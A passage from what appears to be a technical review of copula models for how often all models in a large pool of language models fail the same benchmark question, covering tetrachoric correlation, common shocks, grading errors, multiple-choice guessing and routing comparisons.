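while their tetrachoric correlation is 0.78. If we put 0.54 into the Gaussian copula, it predicts that both models will miss 11.2% of the questions. The copula then fails to reproduce even the pair it came from, and the error compounds as we add models. On the real data, Chen's average Pearson correlation of 0.53 gives an all-wrong rate of 0.16%, compared with 2.1% for the tetrachoric value.

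On the programming problems, the same mistake turned a ratio of 3.1 into 17. Chen also reports ratios of 30 and 6 for a smaller pool of 15 models, but says they are overstated because they use Pearson correlations. When a Gaussian copula is reported to be wrong by a factor of ten or more on right-or-wrong data, the first thing to check is which correlation was used. A simple test is to compare the copula's predictions with how often each pair of models failed together.

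### Tail dependence or a common shock?

The Clayton result is evidence against Chen's occasional explanation that the gap comes from the Gaussian copula's zero tail dependence. The Clayton copula has a tail-dependence coefficient of 0.69, but it still predicts only half of the observed rate on MATH-500, and its prediction on MATH-Hard is too low by a factor of 6.3. Chen concludes that a common shock, in this case a group of questions that every model gets wrong, better explains the gap.

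A common shock fits the numbers. Suppose 4.5% of the questions are impossible for every model and results on the rest follow a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.70. This reproduces both the results for a typical pair of models and the all-wrong rate of 5.2%, but it has an extra parameter, chosen to match the all-wrong rate it is meant to explain. The Gaussian copula assumes that question difficulty follows a bell curve. Having more very hard questions than that curve allows could also explain the all-wrong rate, even if no question is impossible for every model.

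Counting the questions that nearly all models missed could help separate these explanations. The one-correlation Gaussian copula implies that about 16 of the 330 questions are missed by 60 to 66 of the 67 models. The common-shock version implies only about nine, because it puts more of the joint failures on questions that all 67 models miss. If the true number is well above 16, the distribution of difficulty probably has a heavier tail of hard questions. Chen has released the outcome tables, so other researchers can do this count.

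A common shock would keep the all-wrong rate above some minimum however large the pool, so larger pools offer another test. Kasa and colleagues report how often every model in a pool failed on a set of intermediate algebra problems, using records from a collection of 3,811 models. The rate fell from 40.4% with 100 models to 34.6% with 200, 25.4% with 300 and 22.1% with 500. Any minimum for this collection must therefore be below about 22%, and the rate had not clearly levelled off. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 and an average accuracy of 6% would give 41%, 32%, 28% and 23%. A high all-wrong rate in this collection therefore does not require a shock, although the correlation and accuracy could both be chosen to fit the four rates.

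n this collection, then, a high all-wrong rate does not require a shock, although the example's two values were free to fit the four rates.

### Wrong answer keys and grading errors

A faulty answer key would act as a common shock. If the key to a mathematics problem is wrong, every model that solves it correctly counts as wrong, and only a model that gives the same wrong answer as the key counts as right. A grader that rejects correct answers in an unusual format has a similar effect.

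Chen reports no audit of the MATH-500 answer key, and there is reason to suspect some errors in grading or testing. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that its R1 model answered 97.3% of MATH-500 correctly. That is an average of 13.5 misses in 500 problems, so R1 must have solved at least three of the 17 problems that every model in Chen's pool failed. The pool excluded R1 because it left out models sold purely for long reasoning, but many of its 67 models are newer and stronger than R1. Chen re-ran answers that had been cut off, so the remaining possible causes include the rule for matching answers and limits on how long the models could reason. An earlier grading rule in the same project produced an error of 26 percentage points in one model's accuracy.

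Faulty questions would have to be common to explain the whole gap, because they also raise the correlations between pairs. If ten of the 17 all-wrong problems were faulty and we removed them, seven of the remaining 320 problems (2.2%) would be all-wrong, while the refitted Gaussian copula would predict about 1.0%. We would have to remove about 15 of the 17 for the prediction to match the observed rate. The gap would stop being statistically clear much sooner, because so few all-wrong problems would remain. With ten removed, the difference between the seven observed and the three to four predicted could be due to chance.

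The programming test has better protection against this problem. Chen kept only the 63 of 140 problems for which the grader accepted a known correct Python solution, so at least one program can pass the tests for each remaining problem. The time limit could still be too strict for other correct programs, although Chen allowed three times the official limit.

On the free-response science questions, the all-wrong rate depends heavily on the grading rule. Five language models judged whether each answer matched the reference answer, and the majority decided. By majority vote, all 18 models missed 10 of the 79 questions. That number falls to 3 if one favourable judge is enough and rises to 19 if all five must accept an answer, so the rate ranges from 3.8% to 24.1% for the same answers. All three rules rely on the same reference answers, so none would reveal an error in those references.

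### Multiple choice makes total failure rare

The free-response questions came from GPQA Diamond, which normally gives four answer options per question. Chen removed the options to test whether the format affects joint failure. Among the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's fell from 91% to 77%. The all-wrong rate rose from zero to 12.7%.

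Guessing explains much of this. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question has a one-in-four chance of being right. If 52 models all guessed independently, the chance that every one missed would be about three in ten million. In the common-shock model, guessing keeps each model's chance of failure below 1 on every question, so the all-wrong rate shrinks towards zero as the pool grows. Even when the answer key is wrong, all the models are rarely marked wrong, because some weak model is likely to pick the key's answer by chance.

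The comparison is slightly less clean than Chen suggests, because the pool of models changed along with the question format. The multiple-choice rate comes from 52 models and the free-response rate from 18, and all the models in a smaller pool are more likely to miss the same question. Pool size alone probably does not explain the result, because 18 independent guessers would all miss a four-option question only 0.6% of the time. Comparing the all-wrong rates of the 11 models in both pools would be a better test. Some questions may also have no single correct answer without the options.

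However, only 79 of the 130 questions had usable free-response answers from all 18 models. The models that did answer the other 51 were much less accurate on them, so Chen expects the true all-wrong rate to be higher. Here, too, whether answers are missing is related to accuracy.

Every model in a pool can miss the same question even when the test is multiple choice. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, all 15 models in Chen's pool missed the same 6 of 200 questions (3.0%). In the larger market test, every model was wrong on the same one question out of 124. With ten options, 15 independent guessers would all miss a question 21% of the time, and 67 would do so 0.1% of the time.

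### A smaller pool that the Gaussian copula fits

Turkmen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the Gaussian copula in February 2026. They tested 12 models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. They turned each of 4,183 questions into two yes-or-no items, one proposing the correct answer and the other a randomly chosen wrong one. They then fitted a tetrachoric correlation to each of the 66 pairs of models (average 0.55) and simulated errors from the resulting copula.

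The simulated errors matched the observed failures of each pair of models, as expected, because the fit used those numbers. The number of models wrong on the same item was a more informative comparison, because the fit did not use groups of three or more. Turkmen and colleagues charted the simulated and observed distributions of this number and found a close match, including for the rare items that nine or more models missed. They do not report separately how closely the copula matched how often every model was wrong, and a large relative error would be easy to overlook in such a small bar on the chart.

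Pool size can explain part of the disagreement with Chen. In the common-shock example above, where 4.5% of questions are too hard for every model, a Gaussian copula fitted to the pairs underestimates the all-wrong rate by a factor of 2.5 for 67 models, but by a factor of only 1.3 for 12 models (5.1% predicted, 6.9% true). Both studies could therefore be right about their own pools.

The format probably also matters. On a yes-or-no item, a model with no relevant knowledge is right half the time, and 12 independent guessers would all be wrong only once in 4,096 items. For all the models to fail, they must then share a misconception. Chen's programming test had a pool of similar size and no answer options, but all the models failed together on only five problems, too few to show whether format or pool size matters more. The clearest test would be to draw random groups of 12 from the 67 models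 on MATH-500 and compare the full distribution of simultaneous errors with the copula's.

Turkmen and colleagues also prove that a Gaussian copula can produce joint failures that persist in very large pools, if "joint failure" means that most models are wrong. For a question with a given *u*, the share of models that are wrong settles at a fixed value as the pool grows. If every model has the same error rate ε and every pair the same correlation ρ, that share exceeds one half with probability

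$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

Under a Gaussian copula with an error rate of 25% and a correlation of 0.55, the majority is wrong on 18% of questions, however many models vote. The share of questions that every model gets wrong falls to zero as the number of models grows. The copula may therefore adequately predict when a majority vote fails, even if it is unreliable for predicting when every model fails.

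### Comparing the Gaussian copula with its rivals

Kasa and colleagues compared several dependence models in October 2026, judging them by usefulness rather than fit. Their system sends each question to a few language models from a pool and tries to ensure that at least one answers correctly. The fewer models it has to call for a given failure rate, the better. The simplest version orders the models by direct counting, at each step adding the one that solves the most questions that all the earlier ones missed. Other versions derive the order from failures simulated with a fitted copula.

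The table shows how many more models per question each version called than direct counting did, averaged over ten datasets and several target failure rates. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Source of the order | All pools | 100 models | 500 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of question classes | +0.42 | −0.65 | +2.01 |
| Student-t copula | +1.77 | −0.68 | +4.63 |
| Gaussian copula | +1.97 | −0.09 | +4.13 |
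| Low-rank factor copula | +2.44 | +0.17 | +6.51 |
| Random order | +7.78 | +4.19 | +13.65 |

The Student-t copula, which has tail dependence, was slightly better than the Gaussian with 100 models and slightly worse with 500, so adding tail dependence made little difference to this task. The mixture did best overall among the fitted models. It divides questions into a few hidden classes and gives every model a separate failure rate in each, so one class can consist of questions that nearly every model misses. Its advantage is consistent with something like a common shock, but a good order does not require accurate all-wrong rates, since halving every joint failure probability would leave the order unchanged.

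The copulas in this comparison may also have Chen's original calibration error. Kasa and colleagues describe taking the correlation structure from standardized right-or-wrong failures, which gives Pearson correlations. If they used these for the hidden variables without converting them, the Gaussian, Student-t and factor copulas would all have started with too little dependence.

Even outcome tables can contain too few joint failures to estimate their rate well by direct counting. Kasa and colleagues tried to choose better when to stop calling models by comparing the observed joint failures of the models called so far with those expected if the models failed independently. Across 187 combinations of dataset, pool and target, this correction reduced the number of calls in 21 and increased it in 62. They attribute the poor result to the small number of questions that all the models in a long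 list fail.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the Gaussian copula with three others in a study of whether language models decline to answer the questions they would get wrong. Each model first answered a set of factual questions with permission to refuse, and then had to answer the ones it had refused. The results form a table of four counts, sorted by whether the model first refused and whether its answer was right. Over combinations of 16 models and four prompts, the Gaussian copula had the highest average log-likelihood (−1,832), followed by the Student-t (−1,859), the Gumbel (−2,087) and the Clayton (−2,200).

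This ranking provides almost no information about joint extremes. Pan and colleagues fixed the overall refusal rate and error rate at their observed values, which leaves only one free number in each table of four counts. Adjusting a Gaussian copula's correlation can match that number exactly, whatever the true dependence. The Student-t copula includes the Gaussian as a limiting case, so its best fit cannot be worse. Its lower score must come from the fitting procedure or from limits on its parameters. Pan and colleagues note that such tables contain little information about heavy tails. Distinguishing the copulas would require several cutoffs for each variable, or more than two variables at a time.
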